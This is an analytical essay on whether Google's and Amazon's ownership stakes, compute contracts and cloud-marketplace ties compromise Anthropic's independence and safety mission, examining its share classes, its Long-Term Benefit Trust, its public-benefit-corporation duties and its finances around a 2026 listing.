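# Do Google's and Amazon's stakes compromise Anthropic's independence and safety mission?

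## What Google and Amazon own, and who governs Anthropic

Anthropic is an American AI company founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees. It makes the Claude models, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI safely. Google and Amazon together own 28% of it. They also supply its computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers and sell competing models of their own. These ties raise the question of whether Anthropic can still put safety first when doing so would cost the two companies money.

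Both sides of the dispute argue from the same facts about shares, votes and board seats. Many of these became public only when Anthropic prepared for its November 2026 listing on Nasdaq.

### How Google built its stake

Google invested early, putting in about $300 million in late 2022 for roughly 10% of Anthropic, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had committed to invest up to $2 billion, with $500 million paid at once and the rest over time. Outsiders could only guess at the size of Google's stake until March 2025, when the New York Times reported, from court filings, that Google owned 14% and could own no more than 15%. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. It had agreed to invest another $750 million that year through a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares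 under agreed conditions), which would bring its total investment to more than $3 billion.

In April 2026, Google made a much larger commitment, agreeing to invest $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones (Fortune, 2026). *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus for the initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public), reports that Google had invested about $23 billion in total just before the listing. Google's early investments and the first $10 billion from April account for about $13 billion of that. The other $10 billion or so was probably the first part of the conditional money, since *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $20 billion of Google's commitment was still outstanding just before the listing.

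Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, at the offer price of $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) had noted in October that Google had an option to buy that amount. The purchase was part of a $26 billion private sale to seven chip and cloud companies. Zinner explains that it counted toward what Google had already promised to invest, so $10 billion of that commitment now remains.

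Google owns 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the offer price. That is slightly less than the 14% it held in early 2025, although it has invested about $30 billion since then, because Anthropic's valuation rose so fast that even very large investments bought small stakes.

### Amazon's shares and its unconverted notes

Amazon started later, in September 2023, and took most of its early position as convertible notes. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites Amazon's quarterly report, which lists $8 billion of notes bought between 2023 and 2025. Amazon's total investment has since reached about $18 billion. Amazon did not disclose its percentage, and in June 2026 Fortune gave estimates in the "mid-to-high teens". The prospectus later showed that Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6%, worth about $161 billion.

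EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes its slightly different percentages from a preliminary filing of November 17, when Anthropic expected to sell at $70 to $78 a share. The final figures, at $83 a share, are 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Both sets of figures leave out the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, which would dilute the two stakes slightly.

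Amazon could own much more of Anthropic. It has converted only some of its notes, which convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Converting the rest would create about 1.54 billion new shares and bring Amazon's holding to 3.48 billion. Anthropic's total would also rise, from roughly 13.25 billion shares to 14.8 billion, so Amazon's stake would be 23.6%. The unconverted part is worth about $128 billion at the offer price.

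Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's notes can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%, and that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the listing. The limit applies only to converting notes, so Amazon can hold 14.6% without breaching it if it bought enough of its shares outright or converted them before the limit applied. The two percentages may also rest on different share counts. Fortune's valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including those that employees' options and unconverted notes would create. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 10.7% of that total. The contract would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of the financing agreements it published, including several conversion prices (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

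Either way, a limit that Amazon can waive protects Amazon's own interests, whatever those are, and gives Anthropic little assurance.

Google's agreement also capped its ownership of Anthropic at 15%, but it is unclear whether that cap survived the listing. The 2025 filings describe agreements made while Anthropic was private, and many such agreements lapse or change when a company goes public. Google's 13.4% stake is below the cap, so it doesn't show whether the cap still applies. Google is also unlikely to reach 15% soon. If the remaining $10 billion of its commitment all became shares at $83, its stake would rise only to about 14.1%.

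### What the law requires of Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

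In practice this allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety more than it requires them to. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, points out that PBC status shields them from suits by angry investors when they do. But the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not rank the three interests, so a board could decide in good faith that releasing a profitable model early serves humanity best. Few decisions would breach the directors' duty, because section 365 of the state's corporation law treats it as met if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

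Section 367 lets stockholders sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic would be about 265 million shares, worth about $22 billion, while $2 million buys roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price. The listing therefore made it possible for any mid-sized fund to buy enough shares to sue. Google and Amazon own far more than the minimum, and section 367 makes no exception for shares without votes.

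The people the duty is meant to protect cannot sue to enforce it unless they own enough stock. So a lawsuit to defend the mission would have to come from an investor who thinks Anthropic is being too commercial. Such investors may exist, but it would be unwise to count on them.

### Who elects the board

Because the law gives directors so much discretion, it matters who chooses them. Anthropic divides that power among five classes of stock.

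| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9%, at one vote per share | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but elects four of seven directors | None |
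| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, but votes on a few set matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and investors have no part in the choice.

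The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Before the listing, one of those three seats belonged to investors. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer using the name loops (2026), listed who had elected each director. Ordinary stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, a class sold to investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had left its fourth seat empty. Its directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, not a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie.

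The co-founders' single Class F share (the founder share) decides the three general seats and most other matters that go to stockholders. New stock cannot dilute it. Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the co-founders cannot agree how to use the founder share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. According to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that nobody could replace the whole board in a single year.

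When Anthropic's plans first leaked in September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The fuller account that 凤凰网 relays limits the employees' role to disputes over one of the Trust's four directors, the "designated" director. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses the voting stock.

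This provision could decide who controls the board, because the Trust can fill three seats as it chooses and the founders can fill another three, so the designated seat makes the majority. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee that can contest it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts a "controlled company", which Anthropic is because of the Trust's power over the board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. That goes a little beyond the mechanism as reported, which lets employees block a candidate or keep a sitting director but not install their own choice. Still, he seems right that the real balance of power is between the founders and the Trust. Google and Amazon have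 no vote on either side.

### The vote in numbers

On an ordinary question, such as a stockholder proposal or the election of one of the three general directors, the founder share carries 50.1% of the votes and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. Google and Amazon have no votes, although each owns more of Anthropic than the seven co-founders combined. The co-founders hold about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in all, so they also have some of the 49.9%.

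Class N shares generally convert to Class A when they pass to an unaffiliated buyer, so Google could not gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. If Google sold all 1.77 billion of its shares to unaffiliated buyers, they would be added to at most about 9.5 billion existing Class A shares (the company's total, less what Google and Amazon hold). The buyers would then own at least 15.7% of the enlarged class and have about 7.8 of the 100 votes. The earlier Class A holders would fall from 49.9 votes to about 42.1. The founders would keep their 50.1 votes and still win any vote on which they agreed.

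If Amazon also sold its current shares, the buyers of both stakes would have at least 14 votes, and the outcome would still not change. Buying Class A shares on the open market would not help Google or Amazon either, since every vote they gained would come out of the same 49.9 votes.

There are exceptions. Delaware law gives any class of stock, even nonvoting stock, a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its particular rights, so Google and Amazon could resist an attempt to strip Class N of its economic value. The supermajority override, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change or end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, has its own thresholds.

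The founders' control also depends on their staying and agreeing. If they deadlocked, the founder share would split in the same proportions as Class A. In that case, or if the founder share lapsed, investors who had bought Google's stake would in effect control at least 15.7% of the general vote. They would still vote on only three of the seven seats, and Google, if it had kept its shares, would have no vote on any of them.

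## The case that the stakes compromise Anthropic

Google and Amazon have no general voting rights at Anthropic, so critics look for their influence mainly in the contracts that cover Anthropic's computing power, sales and future funding.

### The critics

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into cloud companies' AI investments. Khan wanted to know whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their money, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). In November 2026 she said Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026).

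Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, a US nonprofit, objected when Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023. The companies had presented the deal as a way to give more people access to safe AI. Vipra thought it showed that "productization has taken over", and she expected Anthropic to struggle to avoid Amazon's influence. She was judging from an announcement, years before outsiders could read the contracts.

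Others worry about the wider economy. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026), Suzanne Kahn asks three researchers, Advait Arun, Matthew Scherer and Brian Chen, about the industry's "circular" structure, in which suppliers finance their own customers. Her questions are about how a downturn would affect ordinary Americans and relate only indirectly to Anthropic's safety decisions.

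Some critics in the AI safety community focus on Anthropic's leaders instead. They say the leaders assured early investors that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and then released models that did. They also accuse the leaders of lobbying to weaken safety laws and quietly loosening the company's own safety policy. They argue that nobody should trust Anthropic to put safety first unless its governance becomes much stronger. These complaints would apply even if Google and Amazon had no stakes, but they make the stakes more worrying because outside pressure does more harm when leaders are inclined to give way.

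### Compute that Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic needs compute (chips and data-centre capacity) to train and run Claude. It buys much of this through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) set out the main terms.

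| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After an unfixed breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
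| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The two minimums total $231.3 billion. That is about a quarter of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, that Anthropic had disclosed by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

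A quarter understates Google and Amazon's share of what Anthropic is firmly bound to pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights. Excluding that money, the two companies account for about a third.

Google's technology may also account for much of the rest. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from the chip company Broadcom by October. Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips, called TPUs, but the lease figure does not separate TPUs from other equipment. If all of it were TPUs, Google's cloud and Google-designed chips would together make up about $283 billion of the $900.9 billion, and adding Amazon's minimum would bring the two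 companies' share to about 44%. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which it leaves out of the total.

Leased chips give Google less control than its cloud does, because Google cannot divert a chip in someone else's data centre. Partly for that reason, Anthropic is pursuing a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners find the sites and power and Anthropic leases the compute from them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the plan as a way to depend less on competitors.

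A minimum commitment also binds the supplier, which must deliver the capacity to earn the money. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the contracted future revenue that Amazon's cloud business reported in September, so Amazon has a lot to lose. But the contracts probably still let suppliers put pressure on Anthropic over who gets scarce new chips first, how fast extra capacity arrives and what the next contract will cost. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its suppliers could serve themselves first or favour other customers, including rival AI companies they have also funded.

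### Sales through a rival's shop

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, an online store where the cloud provider keeps a fee on each sale. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. The 2026 share was roughly $14.6 billion. Some of it came through Microsoft, so the share through Google and Amazon was lower. The fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

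Google and Amazon could use this position through ordinary business decisions, such as raising their fee at the next negotiation or promoting Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models more heavily to the same buyers. Anthropic has some protection because it signs contracts with these customers directly and could try to keep them if either company treated it unfavorably on its marketplace.

The arrangement also gives Google and Amazon an inside view of a rival's business. Anthropic acknowledges that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". As suppliers, they can also learn how much compute Anthropic needs and when, and they might infer from a large order that it plans a new model. But during Khan's inquiry, The Information reported that neither company had access to Claude's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy the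 model.

The Monexus (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amazon also told US officials about concerns with Anthropic's models before Washington's crackdown on the company in June 2026. The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* attributes the concerns to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a rival, which gave it mixed motives for such a warning. Jassy may still have been right to raise the concerns, and Amazon may not have learned of the problem through its partnership.

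Anthropic itself tells buyers of its stock that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". This disclosure shows that critics did not invent the conflict. It is weak evidence that any partner has abused its position, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

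### Funding with conditions

Google and Amazon have tied their remaining investments to Anthropic's growth. Google's depends on Anthropic meeting targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, and on conditions in certain compute contracts with other companies. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity figures in the contracts it published.

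A board that delayed a model for safety reasons could therefore miss a revenue target and have to wait for the investment. But this money no longer gives the two companies much leverage. Google's remaining $10 billion and Amazon's offer total about $25 billion, while Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $107 billion more in November. Zinner adds that Anthropic says it has beaten every Google revenue target so far.

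The pressure was probably greater when Anthropic had less money. In 2025, while Anthropic was considering investment from Gulf states, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to staff that the promise of future investment could give investors "some soft power". He proposed that Anthropic see how much it could raise without agreeing to demands and "hold firm if they ask". The same reasoning applies to any investor whose future funding a company is relying on, including Google and Amazon in the early years of their investments.

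Amazon holds $6.2 billion of Anthropic's older convertible notes. If these come due unconverted, Amazon can recover the debt by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. It has little reason to do so now, because the shares it could get by converting are worth far more than the debt. The right would matter mainly if Anthropic's value collapsed, which is also when Anthropic would most need the cash.

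### What US regulators did

The FTC inquiry ended in a staff report in January 2025, days before Khan left office. According to Prometheus Root's profile of Khan, the staff described equity stakes, revenue shares, exclusivity clauses, compute commitments and talent-sharing in Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They warned that such terms could make it costly for an AI developer to change cloud provider, and could give the provider sensitive information about the developer. These warnings support the critics' concerns about compute and information. But the staff were studying competition, not safety, and they wrote before Anthropic signed its much larger contracts of 2026.

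The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, went further. After winning a 2024 ruling that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in internet search, it proposed that November that Google sell its stakes in AI companies as part of the remedy. Anthropic opposed this, and its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

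Critics can fairly cite Brown's words as an admission that Anthropic depended on Google, but they are poor evidence that Google steered the company. A forced sale of 14% of a private company would have hurt its share price and fundraising even if Google had been a passive owner. The harm would be smaller today because Anthropic has far more cash and its shares trade publicly. The episode does establish that the stake gave Anthropic a reason to side with Google against a regulator.

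### The pressure to race

The critics' broadest argument is that an AI company with huge investments and fixed compute bills must increase its revenue quickly, and that the surest way to do so is to release stronger models sooner. Each delay for safety testing then costs the company more than it would cost a smaller one.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, which is more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion ($17 billion for the quarter). It would still owe this money if it slowed down. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would have to find other work for much of the remaining capacity or pay for idle chips. Safety research could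 use some of it, but would bring in no revenue.

How fast Anthropic must grow depends on the return its compute commitments have to earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) reports a Financial Times calculation that assumes a 20% after-tax return on the full $900.9 billion. That return would be about $180 billion, so the $602 billion is presumably the yearly revenue needed at a 30% profit margin, which would be nearly nine times Anthropic's current pace. The test seems too harsh, since much of the $900.9 billion is future rent, a running cost rather than capital on which investors expect a return.

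Anthropic would need less growth simply to pay its bills. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. To cover that, its revenue would have to rise to a little over one and a half times its current pace, and further to cover salaries and other costs. Revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter alone. Anthropic could therefore pay its bills with much less growth than it has recently had, and a delay of some months would probably not endanger it.

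Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay for them if demand is weak. The resulting financial margin could also cover a safety delay. But Anthropic could spend that margin only once, so a pause would be much harder to afford in a year when weak demand was already using it up.

Anthropic's reply to the race argument dates from its early years. The company's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so a company that wants to study them must work with such models. Later versions of this reply add that only a company at the frontier can influence how its rivals and governments behave. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it justifies almost any amount of spending, because a company that must stay at the frontier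 has to raise the money however much it costs.

Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models a few weeks before Anthropic filed publicly for its listing in October 2026, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If investors had fully captured Anthropic, its chief executive would be unlikely to call for a slowdown just before asking the public for money. The wider alarm about AI safety that September did not hold up the listing. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, correctly reported that it was still likely to happen in 2026.

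Mowshowitz reads the filing as a commitment to accept outside evaluators inside the company, but he says Anthropic's offer to slow down applies only if the whole industry slows down too. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

A company sincerely worried about safety could take this position, because stopping alone might only hand the lead to less careful rivals. A company under pressure from its investors could take it too, because calling for a joint slowdown requires nothing of it until the others agree. The essay therefore weakens the crudest version of the race argument but not the more careful one. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments during a joint slowdown, so it has a financial reason to prefer one that lets it keep selling its existing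 models.

### Google and Amazon, or any investor

Most of the pressure to race would exist without Google and Amazon. About three quarters of Anthropic's financial commitments are to other companies, and its new public shareholders also want growth. Critics in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety. Amodei answered at the opening bell that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

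Google and Amazon have interests that ordinary investors do not. When Claude beats Gemini, a pension fund that owns Anthropic shares gains, while Google gains on its shares but loses customers for its own model. As a compute supplier, Google would like Anthropic to buy more chips, but as a competitor it might welcome a delay to Claude's next release. These interests create a less predictable danger than a steady push against safety, since a partner might favour its own models or ration chips for reasons unrelated to Claude's safety.

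The stakes account for little of this. If Google and Amazon sold all their shares, Anthropic would still owe them at least $231 billion for compute, sell through their marketplaces and reveal its prices to them. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, a small fraction of what either company has put in, yet it also supplies Anthropic with compute, resells Claude and offers competing models.

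## The case that Anthropic remains independent

Anthropic's defenders accept that it depends on Google and Amazon for chips and sales. But they argue that neither company controls it, because neither can choose its leaders and both would lose money by harming it.

### Investors who cannot dismiss anyone

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class N shares that Google and Amazon hold "have no voting rights, except as otherwise required by law". An investor with 14% of an ordinary company would vote on every director and might well have a board seat. Google and Amazon have neither at Anthropic, so they cannot remove a director for voting to delay a model.

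Google's and Amazon's lack of votes matters much more than the caps on their ownership. Zinner reports that Google can waive its limit, now 14.99%, just as Amazon can. But even a 30% holding of Class N stock would not let either company elect a director.

Critics reply that a supplier can pressure a company without voting. Zinner grants that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but adds that this doesn't prove anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't settle what the suppliers could do in a crisis.

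OpenAI had such a crisis in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had no board seat but "played a key role" in negotiating his return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Defends Partnerships With Amazon, Google* (2024). Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, so the directors faced losing most of the company's workforce. Google or Amazon could make the same offer if Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei, and the share classes would not prevent it.

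Lichtenberg compares the Class N arrangement with an older, milder case, Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which also came without votes. In the same deal, Apple agreed to make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, so Microsoft got what it wanted by contract without needing a vote.

Because Google and Amazon have no votes, they have almost no power to replace Anthropic's directors. The lack of votes doesn't affect what they can obtain by bargaining, which depends on how badly each side needs the other.

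### Two rival backers

In May 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that having two large partners made the company freer than one that relied on a single partner. He told a Bloomberg conference that "that independence and that choice" set Anthropic's arrangements apart from some of the other deals. Google had by then agreed to invest $2 billion in Anthropic and Amazon $4 billion, while Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. US and UK regulators were examining large technology companies' deals with AI start-ups at the time.

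Suppose one supplier demands a higher marketplace fee and threatens to withhold chips if Anthropic refuses. If Anthropic has no other supplier, refusing could destroy its whole business, so it would accept almost any demand. If a second supplier is ready to take over the work, Anthropic can refuse any demand that would hurt it more than the expense and delay of moving. The threat is also less believable, because a supplier that carried it out would hand a very large customer to its main competitor.

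This reasoning is sound if the second supplier has chips to spare, which was plausible in 2024 for a company of Anthropic's size. Amodei said at the same conference that training a model cost about $100 million and would eventually cost $100 billion. A customer spending that much cannot move to another cloud in a week. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the market for compute "intensely competitive". When chips are scarce, Amazon might want to take over Google's share of the work but lack the capacity.

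Anthropic can leave its 2026 contracts with Google and Amazon early only if a breach goes unfixed. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would probably be in breach and could lose most of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. This protects Anthropic well against a cutoff, but much less against milder pressure, such as slow delivery of capacity beyond the agreed amount. That would not breach the contract, and Anthropic would still owe the minimum payment even if it took its work elsewhere.

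Rivalry between Google and Amazon also helps Anthropic stay independent only where the two want different things. Both sell models that compete with Claude, take a fee on Claude sales, and earn more when Anthropic uses more compute. Each could push for higher fees or faster growth without consulting the other. If Anthropic wanted to slow down for safety reasons, it could not expect Amazon to offer better terms for doing so than Google did.

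Amodei's argument was a good answer to the worry that one company would capture Anthropic, as many people thought Microsoft had captured OpenAI, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about safety. Anthropic also differs less from OpenAI in this respect now that OpenAI buys compute from several companies, including Amazon.

### More suppliers, and the cost of moving between them

By late 2026 Anthropic had many more suppliers than the two it started with. Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed large contracts with it. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen ties with suppliers, investors and hosts. One is a commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that the prospectus does not name.

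SpaceXAI has quickly become one of Anthropic's most important compute suppliers. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon together average about $2.3 billion a month over the length of the contracts. Anthropic may well spend more than these minimums, but on these figures it no longer relies on its two big shareholders for most of its compute.

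Unlike the Google and Amazon contracts, the SpaceXAI contracts let either side cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so Anthropic could lose this capacity even if it wants to keep it. SpaceXAI also makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude. All four of Anthropic's large cloud suppliers sell rival models, so adding suppliers has made Anthropic less dependent on any one competitor, but it still depends on competitors as a group.

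Having several suppliers helps Anthropic only if it can move work among them. Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs) need different low-level software, so engineers have to adapt and retest a model before it runs well on a new type. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns each job to a suitable chip across its cloud providers. Forlini quotes the company as saying this took "years of significant investment". Anthropic has therefore already done much of the work needed to switch, which gives it an advantage over a developer that has used only one kind of chip. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, sees the same flexibility as a threat to what Nvidia can charge.

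Training models is probably harder to move between clouds than serving customers is. Serving customers splits into many small jobs that can run in different places, while training a large model ties up thousands of connected chips for long periods. In its funding announcement of May 2026, which the Singaporean state investor GIC also published, Anthropic said Amazon's cloud "remains our primary cloud provider and training partner". A dispute with Amazon in the middle of a training run would therefore be expensive, even if other clouds could keep Claude available to customers.

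Anthropic may not have sought independence for its own sake. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble to meet unexpected demand for Claude. A company short of chips buys from whoever has them. In 2026 that led Anthropic to more suppliers, but in another year it might lead the company back to Google and Amazon. The Anthropic Direct leasing plan is more deliberate, and the company expects it to "represent a growing share" of its compute investments.

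Even under this plan, Anthropic's capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory makers, most of them in East Asia, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). Those companies don't sell rival models, so Anthropic's dependence on them is less of a concern. But they also supply Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can outbid most customers when chips run short.

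### What Google and Amazon would lose

Defenders can also point out that Google and Amazon depend on Anthropic too. Google's holding was worth about $147 billion at the listing price, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost it nearly $15 billion on paper. That is almost as much as the roughly $16.5 billion a year, on average, that Anthropic must pay Google under their compute contract. Lichtenberg puts Google and Amazon's combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion. He adds that Amazon booked $62.9 billion in private-investment gains between January and September 2026, most of them on Anthropic. These gains count toward Amazon's reported profits.

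A company with this much at stake would be foolish to deprive Anthropic of chips to help its own models. This argument is convincing for any threat that would do Anthropic lasting damage, but less so for small advantages. If Google won a few large customers for Gemini by slightly delayed delivery of some extra capacity to Anthropic, the sales could be worth more than the resulting loss on its Anthropic shares.

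The harm would also reach Anthropic sooner than Google. Anthropic's customers would find Claude slow or unavailable within days of the loss of capacity. Google could use the freed chips itself or rent them to someone else, and its loss on the shares would remain on paper unless it sold them.

At most, the argument shows that Google and Amazon want Anthropic to prosper. Owners who want a company to prosper usually want it to grow, and the revenue and compute targets attached to the two companies' remaining funding reward growth.

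Google and Amazon have some financial interest in safety, because a serious accident caused by a Claude model would lower the value of Anthropic's shares and might drive customers away. But that interest extends only to harm that would cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's stated purpose also covers harm to people who are neither shareholders nor customers, and investors lose nothing from such harm unless a court, a regulator or the public holds the company responsible.

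### Money in hand

The public listing largely ended Anthropic's reliance on its backers' next payment. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to chip and cloud companies. These figures include the extra shares the underwriting banks had an option to buy, and the company expects to keep about $117 billion after costs. Google supplied less than a tenth of the money, and Amazon took no part in the private sale.

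If Google withheld the roughly $10 billion it has yet to provide, Anthropic would still have nearly twelve times that amount from the listing alone. Google and Amazon also cannot demand back what they have already paid for shares, so their past investments give them no leverage over how Anthropic spends the money.

Proceeds from the listing would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026 about 1.7 times. Adding the cash and short-term investments Anthropic already held would raise that to about 3.5 times, before counting any revenue.

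Anthropic could therefore afford, for a while, a safety delay that badly damaged sales. If revenue fell to half its third-quarter pace, the company would take in about $34 billion over a year. To meet the commitments, it would need about $37 billion from its reserves, or about 15% of the money it had after the listing. It would also need to cover salaries and other costs.

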